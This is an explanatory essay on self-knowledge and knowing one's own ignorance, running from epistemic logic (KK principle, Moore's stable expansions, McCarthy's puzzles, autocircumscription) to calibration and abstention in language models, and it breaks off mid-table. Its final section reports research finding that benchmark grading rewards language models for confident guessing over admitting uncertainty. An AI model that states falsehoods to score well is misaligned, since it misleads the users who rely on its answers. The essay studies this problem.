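Hintikka accepted positive introspection for knowledge, which philosophers call the KK principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his argument. On this account, evidence for a belief is conclusive if no further inquiry could give the believer a reason to abandon it. Suppose Pat's evidence that the office is closed leaves open the possibility that she does not know it is closed. Further inquiry could then reveal that she does not know, which would be a reason to stop believing it, so her evidence was not conclusive. If knowledge requires conclusive evidence, anyone who knows p can therefore know that they know it.

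Hintikka stressed that this holds only for a very strong concept of knowledge, not for the everyday sense in which we say that animals and small children know things, though they have no concept of knowledge. He thought that many philosophers used the strong concept, but that it was bad for inquiry because it requires conclusive evidence, which makes further discussion pointless.

According to Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, he rejected negative introspection out of hand. It fails when an agent has a false belief. Suppose Pat believes that Mike's number is 333-3333, but Mike changed it last week. Pat thinks she knows his number, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. Reflection won't help her, because her mistake is about Mike's telephone and not her own mind. For this reason, Moore (1985) says in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*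 that agents can reflect directly on what they do not believe, but not on what they do not know.

Many computer scientists use the negative axiom for knowledge all the same. Naumov and Pavlova (2025), in *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, list it among the standard axioms. It suits cases like Zoe's, where knowing something just means having information that rules out the alternatives. Given that nobody can know a falsehood, it also implies positive introspection:

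1. Suppose the agent knows p. Then it does not know that it doesn't know p, since that would be false.
2. By negative introspection, it knows the fact stated in step 1, that it does not know itself to be ignorant of p.
3. Negative introspection also implies that an agent who does not know itself to be ignorant of p must know p. An ideal agent knows this too, so it concludes that it knows p.

Anyone who rejects positive introspection for knowledge therefore has to reject negative introspection as well.

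Pat's problem does not arise for belief, because she is wrong about Mike's number but right that she believes it to be 333-3333. If a program's beliefs are the sentences on a list, whether it believes p depends only on the program, so AI researchers could adopt both axioms for the beliefs of an ideal program. The standard logic of belief, KD45, combines these axioms with the requirements that beliefs be consistent and include their own logical consequences. However, Ahrenbach uses Löb's theorem to show that this combination is inconsistent once the agent can reason about self-referential sentences.

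### Moore's older brother

Moore concluded that he had no older brother because he knew of none and believed that he would know if he had one. Neither of his parents had told him so, and he had not pieced it together from other evidence. Moore called such reasoning autoepistemic, meaning that it concerns one's own knowledge or belief.

He contrasted it with default reasoning, such as concluding that he was probably an eldest son because he had graduated from MIT and most MIT graduates are eldest sons. A default conclusion can be false even if its premises are true, but the conclusion about the brother can be false only if one of its premises is. New information can still overturn it. If Moore's mother had told him about an older brother, he would have dropped the conclusion and realised that one of his premises was false, because he had a brother without knowing it. Moore compared "I believe"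 to words such as "now", because what it refers to depends on the agent's beliefs at the time.

Let b mean "I have an older brother". The premise is b → Bb, "if I have an older brother, I believe that I do" (Moore wrote L instead of B). In ordinary logic, deriving ¬b from this premise also requires ¬Bb, which the agent obtains by noticing that b is not among its beliefs.

Moore adopted the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's three conditions for an ideal agent's set of beliefs, T. T contains whatever follows from its members by ordinary propositional logic. If p is in T, so is Bp. If p is not in T, then ¬Bp is in T. Stalnaker called such a state of belief stable, because an ideal agent in it could draw no further conclusions. The last two conditions restate the introspection axioms as rules about what T contains.

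Stability does not stop an agent from believing things for no reason. Moore therefore also required that every belief rest on the agent's premises, A, and on its introspection, an assumption that Levesque later developed into a logic of "only knowing". A set T that meets both requirements is a *stable expansion* of A:

T = all propositional consequences of A ∪ {Bp : p is in T} ∪ {¬Bp : p is not in T}

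T appears on both sides, which makes it a fixed point. To test a candidate for T, one adds to the premises the introspective reports that would be true of T, derives everything that follows, and checks whether the result is T. An agent cannot simply build T one inference at a time, because a conclusion it drew from not believing p may lose its support if it later derives p.

An earlier logic by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle left out the set {Bp : p is in T}. Moore observed that their ideal agents knew everything about what they did not believe but might know nothing about what they did believe.

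Now take the premise ¬Bp → q, with p as "someone has moved the meeting" and q as "the meeting is at noon". In words, if I do not believe that someone has moved the meeting, it is at noon. There are three candidates to consider:

- **A set with q but not p.** The agent adds ¬Bp, derives q and finds no way to derive p. The set reproduces itself.
- **A set with p.** The agent adds Bp. This gives no reason to believe p, and neither does the premise, so p drops out.
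- **A set with neither.** The agent adds ¬Bp and derives q, which the set was supposed to lack.

The premise therefore has exactly one stable expansion, in which the agent believes that the meeting is at noon. The older-brother premise also has exactly one, which contains ¬b.

The premise Bp → p, "if I believe p, then p", has two stable expansions. If p is not in the agent's belief set, the agent adds ¬Bp and cannot derive p, so it ends up with the same set. If p is in the set, the agent adds Bp and derives p from the premise, so it again ends up with the same set. In this second expansion, the agent's only ground for believing p is that it believes p.

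This can be harmless. Someone who will pass an exam if she believes she will pass can coherently believe it or not, and believing it would make it true. But if p is "this bridge is safe", the same reasoning lets an engineer certify the bridge because she is confident that it is safe. Every stable set contains Bp → p as a *conclusion*, since an ideal agent takes its own beliefs to be true, but as a *premise* it can support any belief. Moore remarked that an agent who assumes he is infallible "is liable to believe anything".

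In *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński treat the self-supporting belief as a defect in Moore's logic. Moore had suggested reading such premises as inference rules, and the rule "if p is a theorem, then p" should never produce p, because the agent would have to prove p first. They recommend assuming ignorance unless there is a non-circular derivation, and argue that Raymond Reiter's 1980 default logic already worked this way. I find this persuasive for a program that should believe only what it can prove.

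Some premises have no stable expansion. Given ¬Bp → p, "if I do not believe p, then p", an agent that does not believe p derives p, but an agent that believes p has no support for it. The pair ¬Bp → q and ¬Bq → p has two expansions, one with q and one with p, and the logic gives no basis for preferring either. Perfect introspection therefore does not guarantee that an agent's premises determine what it should believe.

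### Trees, cold mornings and computing time

The best-known argument against positive introspection for knowledge comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In his example, Mr Magoo, who has poor eyesight, looks at a distant tree that is, say, 600 inches tall. He can't judge its height to the inch, so if it were 11 inches tall, he couldn't tell that it wasn't 10. He is aware of this limit, so he knows, for any number i, that if he knows the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall either.

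Magoo can see that the tree is not 10 inches tall. By positive introspection he knows that he knows this, so he can deduce that it is not 11 inches tall and, by repeating the argument, that it is not 12. After 590 steps he has deduced that the tree is not 600 inches tall, when in fact it is. Williamson blamed positive introspection, because he held that knowledge needs a margin for error and that knowing that one knows needs a wider one.

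Williamson also argued that the problem extends to feelings. Suppose someone feels freezing at dawn, warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next, and feels hot by noon. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold a millisecond later, since otherwise her belief could too easily have been false. If she also knew she felt cold whenever she did, then feeling cold at any moment would imply feeling cold at the next, and she would still feel cold at noon. She feels hot at noon, so at some earlier moment she must feel cold without being able to know it. Williamson drew the same conclusion about any condition that a person can gain or lose gradually, including knowledge.

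Philosophers have attacked several steps of Williamson's argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to the rule that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. A man drinks a glass of pure water that a woman would have poisoned if she had not just won the lottery. He could easily have been wrong about the water, but he seems to know that it is pure. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) argues that the key premise about the tree is ambiguous and, when properly stated, no longer supports Williamson's conclusion.

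Williamson's argument has little force against a program that stores sentences, because each sentence is either stored or not. But a language model's ability to answer a question comes in degrees. It might answer correctly in 52 of 100 attempts, and in 48 if someone rewords the question slightly. Near the boundary between being able and unable to answer, some wrong self-reports seem unavoidable, so an evaluator should count them separately from claims that the model can answer questions it always gets wrong.

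The other objection is computational. To believe correctly that it does not believe p, an ideal agent must establish that p does not follow from its beliefs, and in full first-order logic no procedure can always do that. Even in propositional logic, the work grows quickly. A straightforward algorithm for finding stable expansions guesses, for each sentence that follows "I believe" in the premises, whether the agent believes it, and then tests the guess. Twenty such sentences allow 2²⁰ guesses, slightly more than a million, and each test may require many proofs. Real agents also have to act while they are still reasoning. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* starts from this constraint and presents a program that solves Moore's brother problem in real time.

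Moore agreed that no finite agent could satisfy his axioms. He called the logic a competence model, which assumes unlimited time and memory and describes what rational agents should approach as their resources grow. A programming language's specification plays a similar role, because a compiler that only approximates it can still be useful. This answers the objection about limited time and memory well, but it answers Williamson less well, because more time to reason would not help his Magoo see the tree any better.

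David Israel, who worked with Moore, proposed a less demanding axiom, Bp → ¬B¬Bp, which says that an agent that believes p does not believe that it lacks that belief. The agent may still have no opinion about many of its own beliefs. When people rely on a system, a false report about its own beliefs is often more harmful than no report.

### The axioms as two rates

An evaluator can measure how often a language model's reports about its abilities agree with those abilities, although nobody can check the model against these axioms by reading a list of its beliefs. In one conversation, she asks the model whether it can answer a question. She then asks the question itself several times, in separate conversations, and counts the model as able to answer if it is right more than half the time. The numbers below, for 100 questions, are invented.

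| | Says it can answer | Says it cannot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can answer | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Cannot answer | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Positive introspection becomes the share of answerable questions that the model says it can answer (54 of 60, or 90%). In the six failures, the model resembles an unconfident examinee who answers correctly but thinks he is guessing. Negative introspection becomes the share of unanswerable questions that the model says it cannot answer (24 of 40, or 60%).

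Both rates are necessary. A model that always says "I can" scores 100% on the positive rate and 0% on the negative one. A model that says "I can" at random for 70% of questions scores about 70% and 30%. The two rates add up to about 100% for any model whose reports are unrelated to its abilities, whereas the rates in the table add up to 150%.

A user usually needs the reverse rates, which measure how often the model's reports about itself are correct. When this model reports that it can answer, it is correct in 54 of 70 cases (77%), and when it reports that it cannot, it is correct in 24 of 30 (80%). Moore's ideal agent needs no separate test for these rates, because a consistent stable set contains Bp only if it contains p, and ¬Bp only if it does not contain p. For a language model, the rates also depend on how hard the questions are. If the model reports degrees of confidence instead of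 yes or no, the evaluator can also measure its calibration.

The table tests knowledge, since an answer counts only if it is correct. This makes a high negative rate hard to achieve, because a model may not know that its answer is wrong, just as Pat could not know she had the wrong number for Mike. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer every time to 10 of the 16 questions in the lower left cell, and has no settled answer to the other 30 unanswerable questions. It has false beliefs about those 10. If the evaluator instead checks whether the model's reports match its settled answers, right or wrong, the positive rate becomes 64 of 70, or 91%, and the negative rate rises to 24 of 30, or 80%. The remaining errors are failures to report its own state, whereas the 10 no longer counted as errors were mistakes about the world.

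Neither version of the test shows what caused the reports. Moore's agent believes Bp because p is among its beliefs. A language model could produce every number in the table by saying "I cannot" whenever a question mentions an obscure village, and an outsider who had seen enough of its past answers could do the same. To tell the difference, one could train the model on the answers it lacked and then ask again whether it can answer. If its reports depend on what it has stored, they should change, but if they depend only on how obscure the village sounds, it will keep saying it cannot answer questions it now gets right.

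## Proving that one does not know

A model that outputs "I cannot answer" whenever a village sounds obscure is reporting ignorance without checking what it has stored. McCarthy wanted programs to be able to conclude by valid reasoning that they do not know something, and then use that conclusion as a premise. He used the term non-knowledge for the fact that an agent does not know something.

It is harder for a program to prove that it does not know something than to prove that it does. A program that has derived "the office is closed" has shown that it knows this, whatever else is in its knowledge base. To show that it does not know whether Mike is at home, it must show that neither answer can be derived from the entire knowledge base. It can generate derivations one after another, and it will eventually find one that settles the question if one exists. If none exists, the search may never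 end, and the program can't tell whether such a derivation is still to come.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem creates another obstacle. It applies to any theory, here a set of axioms and whatever follows from them, that contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

1. Everything follows from an inconsistent theory.
2. So if even one sentence does not follow from a theory, the theory is consistent.
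3. A program that could prove "p does not follow from my theory", using only that theory, could therefore prove that the theory is consistent.
4. Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this kind allows such a proof.

Perlis (1988) pointed out in *Autocircumscription* that the program can't prove, for any sentence p, that p does not follow from its axioms. Even though it can prove that 2 + 2 is not 5, it can't prove that "2 + 2 = 5" does not follow from its axioms. AI researchers found several ways round these obstacles, but each depends on an assumption that needs to be justified.

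### Striking out possible worlds

McCarthy's test case was an old puzzle about wise men. A king puts a white or black spot on each man's forehead and announces that at least one spot is white. The men can see and hear each other, but none can see his own spot. The king repeatedly asks them whether they know the colour of their spots. In *Formalization of Two Puzzles Involving Knowledge*, McCarthy (1981) put into logic a version in which three men, all with white spots, answer "no" twice and "yes" after that.

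Two men are enough to show the method. WB stands for the world in which the first man's spot is white and the second man's is black. The real world is WW.

| World | Before the king speaks | After the king speaks | After both men say "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| WW | possible | possible | possible |
| WB | possible | possible | struck out |
| BW | possible | possible | struck out |
| BB | possible | struck out | struck out |

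After the king's announcement, the first man sees a white spot, so he may be in WW or BW. His own spot is white in WW and black in BW, so he does not know its colour and says "no". In WB he would have seen a black spot and known that his own was white, so his "no" rules out WB. The second man's "no" rules out BW in the same way. When the king asks again, only WW is left and both men say "yes".

In McCarthy's notation, A(w1, w2, p, t) means that in world w1, at time t, person p considers w2 possible. In the wise men puzzle, a man knows the colour of his spot if it is the same in all the worlds he considers possible. To prove that he doesn't know it, it is enough to find one of those worlds in which the colour is different. When a person learns something, only the worlds he considered possible at time t in which it is true remain possible for him at time t + 1. McCarthy had a computer check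 a proof that the third wise man knows his colour after two rounds. One step proved that the other two did not know theirs before then.

The difficulty is justifying the assumption that the possible worlds exist. For the wise men puzzle, McCarthy added an axiom that the men all know that none of them knows more than what he can see and what the king has told them. He called this "asserting the existence of enough possible worlds". The men's initial ignorance is therefore a premise, which the puzzle's author is entitled to supply, and McCarthy uses the logic only to derive how that ignorance changes as they speak.

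In a second puzzle, which the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published in 1969, the solver has to infer two numbers from what people say they don't know. Somebody chooses two whole numbers from 2 to 99, which may be equal, and tells Mr. S their sum and Mr. P their product. Mr. P says that he does not know the numbers. Mr. S replies that he knew that, and that he doesn't know them either. Mr. P says that he now knows them, and then Mr. S says that he does too. The numbers are 4 and 13, and the conversation works as follows:

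1. Mr. P has the product 52, which could be 4 × 13 or 2 × 26, so he does not know the numbers.
2. Mr. S has the sum 17, which leaves seven pairs, from 2 and 15 to 8 and 9. The product of each pair can also come from some other pair, so Mr. S knew that Mr. P could not know the numbers.
3. Mr. P considers 2 and 26. Their sum is 28, which is also 5 + 23. If the numbers were 5 and 23, Mr. P would have had the product 115 and known them at once, so with a sum of 28 Mr. S could not have been sure of Mr. P's ignorance. This leaves 4 and 13.
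4. Mr. S goes through his seven pairs and finds that only 4 and 13 would have let Mr. P work out the answer. With 2 and 15, for example, Mr. P would have had the product 30 and could not have ruled out 5 and 6. Their sum, 11, would also have made Mr. S sure of Mr. P's ignorance.

The formal version again starts with an axiom about ignorance. For every pair with the right sum, Mr. S considers at least one world possible where those are the numbers. Ma Xiwen of Peking University used the proof checker to reduce the conversation to a purely arithmetical condition, which only 4 and 13 satisfy.

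The axioms did not satisfy McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, because they had been written for one puzzle. He wanted a program to solve the puzzle from general facts about knowledge, which a robot could also use to reason about what travel agents know. The puzzles also list every alternative, but a robot trying to determine whether it knows Mike's number has no such list to start from.

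### Sitting or standing

Another way around Gödel's theorem is to prove relative consistency. The program tries to prove only that *if* its theory is consistent, p does not follow from it. Gödel had used this method on the continuum hypothesis, a question about infinite sets. McCarthy thought that the cases of most interest in AI would not require the complications that Gödel needed.

The standard example in AI concerns two presidents. Kraus, Perlis and Horty (1991), in *Reasoning about Ignorance*, asked how George Bush could conclude that he did not know whether Mikhail Gorbachev was standing or sitting. According to McCarthy, they also dealt with how Bush could conclude that Gorbachev did not know this about him. They used a method called autocircumscription, which Perlis had already applied to the same question about Ronald Reagan. With Gorbachev in Reagan's place, Perlis's axioms are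 as follows, where ↔ means "if and only if":

1. Seated(Bill)
2. ¬Seated(Sue)
3. Seated(x) ↔ ¬Standing(x), for every x
4. Gorbachev ≠ Bill
5. Gorbachev ≠ Sue

If we read "Seated" as "is Bill" and "Standing" as "is not Bill", Axiom 1 becomes "Bill is Bill". Axiom 2 becomes "Sue is not Bill", which is true because one of them is seated and the other is not. Axiom 3 becomes trivial, and the last two do not change. All five axioms are still true, but "Gorbachev is seated" has become "Gorbachev is Bill", which is false.

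This shows that if the axioms are consistent, "Gorbachev is seated" does not follow from them. Any derivation of it would remain valid under the new reading and end in "Gorbachev is Bill", which contradicts axiom 4. The same argument, with "Seated" read as "is not Sue" and "Standing" as "is Sue", shows that "Gorbachev is standing" does not follow either.

Autocircumscription lets the program draw this conclusion itself, using an extra axiom schema, a pattern that yields one axiom for each way of filling it in. In simplified form it is:

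A[Z] ∧ ¬W[Z] → ¬K(W[P])

Here P stands for the original predicates, such as Seated, and Z for their new readings. A is the conjunction of the axioms, W is the sentence to test, and K means "I have concluded". If A holds under the new readings and W does not, the program may infer that it has not concluded W. It can prove both conditions by ordinary derivation, so it no longer has to search through every possible proof of W.

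This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because K refers only to what follows from the original axioms, and the program reasons about them in a larger theory. Perlis proved that if the original axioms are consistent and do not mention K, then the larger theory is also consistent and every conclusion it reaches of the form ¬K(W) is correct. If the original axioms are inconsistent, every such conclusion is wrong, because every sentence follows from them.

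The schema can also supply the missing step in Moore's argument about his brother. If the program reads "brother" as true of nobody, it can conclude that it does not know Carl to be its brother. But the program has to find a suitable reading, and no procedure can do so in every case. Perlis expected the method to handle perhaps most cases of interest in common-sense reasoning, though his paper works through only a few small ones.

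In *Towards Realistic Autocognitive Inference*, Morbini and Schubert (2006) objected to approaches that make a program verify that a sentence does not follow from what it knows, pointing out that people can say almost instantly what they know. They therefore counted as knowledge only what a quick query of memory returns. If asked whether Bill Clinton is sitting right now, their program would query "sitting" and "not sitting", find neither, and answer that it doesn't know.

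That explains the quick answer, but people also know that thinking harder about Clinton would not help. Morbini and Schubert suggested two reasons. People who try to plan a way to work out the answer can't think of one, and they know that posture changes too unpredictably to determine without an observation or a live report.

Their example shows how this can change. Suppose a mathematician phones from an event that Clinton is attending and says that Clinton is sitting if and only if the square root of 123,454,321 is a whole number containing a 1. The square root is 11,111, so Clinton is sitting. Most people will not know this immediately but will know how to work it out.

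### When the list is complete

A program can avoid most of this work if its designer can guarantee that its information is complete. Take an invented database of direct flights:

1. Boston to Chicago
2. Boston to Denver
3. Chicago to Seattle

If someone asks for a direct flight from Boston to Seattle, the program searches the list, finds none and answers "no". It relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats any basic fact that does not follow from the database as false. The programming language Prolog uses a related rule called negation as failure. Prolog tries to prove p, and if the attempt ends without success, it concludes "not p".

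The answer is correct if the list contains every direct flight. But if the list covers only one airline and another flies direct from Boston to Seattle, the "no" is false, and the program should have said that it did not know.

Perlis separated two steps that the closed-world assumption combines. The first, which he called the oracle, establishes that the program has not concluded p. The second, the jump, concludes that p is false. For a short list of flights, the oracle is easy because the search always ends, but the jump also requires assuming that the list is complete. The jump can even produce a contradiction. Suppose the program learns that Mike is flying to Denver or Chicago, but not which. It can correctly conclude that it doesn't know he is flying to Denver and doesn't know he is flying to Chicago. But if it then concludes that he is flying to neither, it contradicts what it learned.

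McCarthy's 1990 paper includes a Prolog program that counts a container as sterile if it can't find a live bacterium inside. He listed four bacteria in two containers, one of which was hot, and the program correctly reported that only the hot container was sterile. It would also call a third container sterile if nobody had examined it, because no bacteria would be on record for it.

In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975) studied this problem with SCHOLAR, a program that taught geography through conversation. They contrasted geography with a catalogue of moon rocks. If the catalogue lists no basaltic rocks, "no" is a sensible answer to whether astronauts brought any back. But if SCHOLAR has no record of volcanoes in the United States, it should say it doesn't know whether there are any.

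Even in geography, people know some sets completely. Most American adults know the states well enough to say that Moldavia isn't one of them, even if they can't list all fifty. They can't say whether some American town is called Moldavia, but they can rule it out as a major American city. Collins and colleagues therefore proposed marking the complete sets in memory, since these are rare. They also observed that a set one person knows completely may be open for another. A program that uses this method has to record which of its own lists are complete, which is a form of self-knowledge.

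### All I know

In the puzzles, an axiom written by hand ensures that the characters know nothing extra. In *An Axiomatization of Knowledge and the Example of the Wise Man Puzzle*, McCarthy (1975) assumed that the first two wise men did not know their colours. In a note added in 1977, he reported that Chris Goad had since found axioms to express that a person knows only what follows from certain facts. These axioms made it possible to prove that the men did not know their colours, though McCarthy thought them unsatisfactory in various ways.

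Levesque's operator for "all I know is …" expresses the same idea, which logicians call only knowing. In *Mathematical Foundations for Joining Only Knowing and Common Knowledge*, Cramer, Pollaci and Bogaerts (2023) say that an agent "only knows" φ when it knows φ and everything it knows follows from φ. In terms of possible worlds, an agent that knows φ rules out every world in which φ is false, and an agent that only knows φ rules out no other worlds.

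Suppose there are just two questions, whether the office is closed and whether Mike is at home. There are four possible worlds, and the office is closed in two of them. An agent that knows the office is closed may also have ruled out one of those two. But if it knows only that the office is closed, it considers both possible. Mike is at home in only one of them, so the agent doesn't know whether he is at home. In general, if ψ does not follow from φ, an agent that only knows φ does not know ψ.

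Cramer and colleagues proved this for a logic with several agents. Having several agents makes the proof much harder because a full description of a world must then include which worlds each agent considers possible, so the obvious definition is circular.

Only knowing describes ignorance exactly, but one must still show that ψ does not follow from φ. Perlis noted that Levesque had not intended his logic as a method of calculation for a reasoning agent. Konolige's *Circumscriptive Ignorance* (1982) took another approach to the wise men's ignorance. According to Perlis, it used a propositional logic in which a program can always decide what follows, but whose language is rather limited.

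McCarthy's complaint that one needs "all I know about the value of x" came from the puzzle of Mr. S and Mr. P. After Mr. S first speaks, all Mr. P knows about the pair of numbers is its product and that its sum is not the sum of two primes. (If it were, the numbers could have been those primes, and Mr. P could have worked them out from their product.) Mr. P presumably also knows thousands of unrelated things, such as his own name. To say "all I know is …" truthfully, he would have to list those too.

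With McCarthy's version he could list two facts, but he would have to be sure that nothing else he knows bears on them. In a puzzle he can be sure, because its author has left everything else out. In ordinary life, a fact's topic is a poor guide to its relevance. In the phone call about Clinton, for example, a square root settled a question about posture.

### "I would have heard of it"

People often draw conclusions from their own ignorance without searching everything they know. When someone asked SCHOLAR whether São Paulo was a port, it replied that it did not know, but that São Paulo was a city. Collins and colleagues described how it could also reason that it knows of less important cities that are ports, so it would probably know if São Paulo were one, and São Paulo is probably not a port. This lack-of-knowledge inference gives the right answer here, since São Paulo is inland.

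Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure he hadn't, because nobody would forget it. Failing to remember a handshake with a minor diplomat would be much weaker evidence that it never happened. Gentner and Collins expected the inference to be stronger for memorable facts and for people who know the subject well.

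To test this, they gave 14 students short stories and asked them to rate how likely various events were, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one story, a niece who knows a lot about birds remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin, and the students rated how likely it was that she had seen a robin and forgotten. For comparison, the students also rated how likely it was that someone who had seen an oriole and a starling had seen a robin, with no mention of memory.

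The average rating was 1.26 when the students had no information about the person's memory, and −0.78 when they learned that the person did not remember the event. In the latter case, it was −1.46 for experts and −0.10 for novices. Ratings for memorable things, such as seeing a robin, fell from 2.39 to −0.97, whereas ratings for less memorable ones, such as seeing a wren, fell only from 0.12 to −0.59. The students were judging other people's memories, so the experiment shows that they believed in the inference, but not that it would give them correct answers about themselves. A second experiment ruled out the theory that people judge someone's expertise by how many similar facts that person can recall.

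Moore's argument about his brother has the same form, with "I would know" as a certain premise. Morbini and Schubert asked what could justify such a premise. A program has no good grounds to assume it would know about any creature with wings unless it has studied every creature. They gave their program, EPILOG, a narrower rule. If it is familiar with a kind of animal, and animals of that kind have some major body part, then it knows that they do. EPILOG was told that it was familiar with pigs and that wings are a major part, and it concluded that pigs have no wings. The rule does not apply to thrips, tiny insects that few people know much about, and most adult thrips have wings. It also does not apply to a pig's appendix, which is not a major part.

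The same analysis works for events. Someone can conclude that the phone did not ring in the last ten minutes if she knows that she was awake, within earshot and able to hear, and that people remember a ring for at least that long. McCarthy's robot needs the same kind of knowledge about its battery sensor before it can infer that the battery is not low.

### What a language model can do

A language model can't search everything it holds. When a Prolog program finds no flight, its search fails, and the program can act on that failure. A language model never fails in this way, because it produces a next token whether or not its weights encode the answer. Asking it a question in several ways is at best a partial search, since Calderon and colleagues found that models often recall a stored fact only after reasoning in writing.

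Sampling a language model repeatedly produces something a little like a set of possible worlds. If the model gives Mike's number as 333-3333 on one attempt and 333-4444 on the next, it has no settled answer. But its answers may all be wrong, whereas the wise men's set of possible worlds was certain to include the real one.

Relative consistency applies least well to language models. A model may well be able to find the new reading of "Seated" if someone writes out the five axioms, but it has no such axioms for what is in its weights. A list of everything it would assert would not help, since the list is probably inconsistent.

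A language model with access to a database can use the closed-world assumption. If it has been told that a table is complete, it can answer "no" when a query returns nothing. Nobody can give it that assurance about its training text, which also ends at some date. If an airline added a flight after that date, the model's failure to recall the flight is no evidence that it doesn't exist.

Language models can judge relevance more easily than McCarthy's programs, which needed somebody to do it for them. Given a long report and a question about one company, a model can usually pick out the relevant passages, including some that a search by topic would miss. It can therefore approximate "all this report tells me about x" fairly well, though it may miss something. "All I know about x" is harder because the model also draws on its weights.

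A language model can also write out a lack-of-knowledge inference, and its training text contains plenty of evidence about which cities are important. But the inference also needs a correct premise about the model itself, that it has no record of São Paulo being a port.

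## Calibration and abstention in language models

A language model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right and decline to answer (abstain) when that probability is too low, although it cannot prove that it lacks an answer.

### Measuring confidence

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

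Suppose three models give the same answers to ten questions, and five of those answers are right. Model A assigns 80% confidence to five answers, four of which are right, and 20% to the other five, one of which is right. Model B assigns 50% to every answer, and Model C assigns 100%.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of such statements. It is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. When Model A states 80%, a right answer contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a wrong one contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

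| | Stated confidence | Calibrated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% for five answers, 20% for five | yes | 0.16 |
| Model B | 50% for all | yes | 0.25 |
| Model C | 100% for all | no | 0.50 |

Model B is calibrated, but its statements don't help anyone decide which answers to trust. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a predictor that always reports the overall frequency of an outcome is calibrated, because calibration constrains only averages over groups of cases. The Brier score also rewards a model for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, so Model A scores better.

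The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a model assigns probability p to its answer being right but states q, its expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, so the model gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating q = p.

### When to answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. This is more than 0 exactly when

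p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold t. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 3 points the threshold is 75%, and with 9 points it is 90%. Without a penalty the threshold is 0, so the model should always guess.

If each wrong answer loses 3 points, Model A answers the five questions for which it states 80% confidence and scores 4 − 3 = 1. Model B abstains on every question and scores 0. Model C answers every question and scores 5 − 15 = −10, although all three models would give the same answers if none abstained.

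The rule assumes that the model can estimate p and uses the estimate when deciding whether to answer. Experiments have found that models often don't use the estimate this way.

### What Kadavath and colleagues measured

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. They first used multiple-choice questions and measured each model's confidence by the probability it gave to each option's letter. The larger models were well calibrated when the questions were in a suitable format.

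Open-ended questions have no lettered options to compare, so the researchers had the model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. They called the probability it gave to "True" P(True). The model judged its answers better when the researchers first showed it several other answers it had produced to the same question.

They also measured P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model can answer a question. To do this, they trained an extra output of the network to predict, before the model proposed any answers, how often its answers to the question would be right. P(IK) is a graded counterpart of McCarthy's Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike)). Neither specifies the answer, which in McCarthy's example is Mike's telephone number.

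The predictor worked well on the kinds of question it was trained on and generalised partly to other kinds, though it was often badly calibrated on them. P(IK) rose when the researchers added a relevant document or a hint for solving a mathematics problem to the prompt, as it should, since either makes the model more likely to succeed.

After post-training with human feedback, Anthropic's models looked overconfident, but adjusting one setting, the temperature, to spread out the output probabilities largely corrected this. The probabilities had become too extreme, but the underlying ranking of likely and unlikely answers had survived.

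### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models state falsehoods because both training and grading reward guessing. They published a fuller version with experiments in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

Their argument about training concerns the model before post-training, when it has only learned to predict text. It shows that such a model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none:

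1. A language model gives every possible statement a probability. Anyone can therefore use it as a classifier, by counting a statement as valid if its probability exceeds a certain cutoff.
2. Some statements defeat every classifier. If a person's birthday does not appear in the training text, nothing distinguishes the true date from the 364 false ones.
3. Kalai and colleagues proved that the share of falsehoods in the model's output is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, measured on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. The proof assumes that possible errors far outnumber valid statements and that the model is calibrated in a weak sense.
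4. Training to predict text produces this weak calibration. Without it, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the statements above the cutoff would improve the predictions, and training would have made that change.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the proof estimates a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because each capital appears many times in the training text.

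The estimate does not explain every error. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though these usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because the network represents the facts poorly, not because the facts were missing from the training data.

Post-training could remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain, but it has not fully done so because of how models are graded. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore 0, and any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of ten influential evaluations that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

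Two OpenAI models show how large the effect can be. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the results were:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
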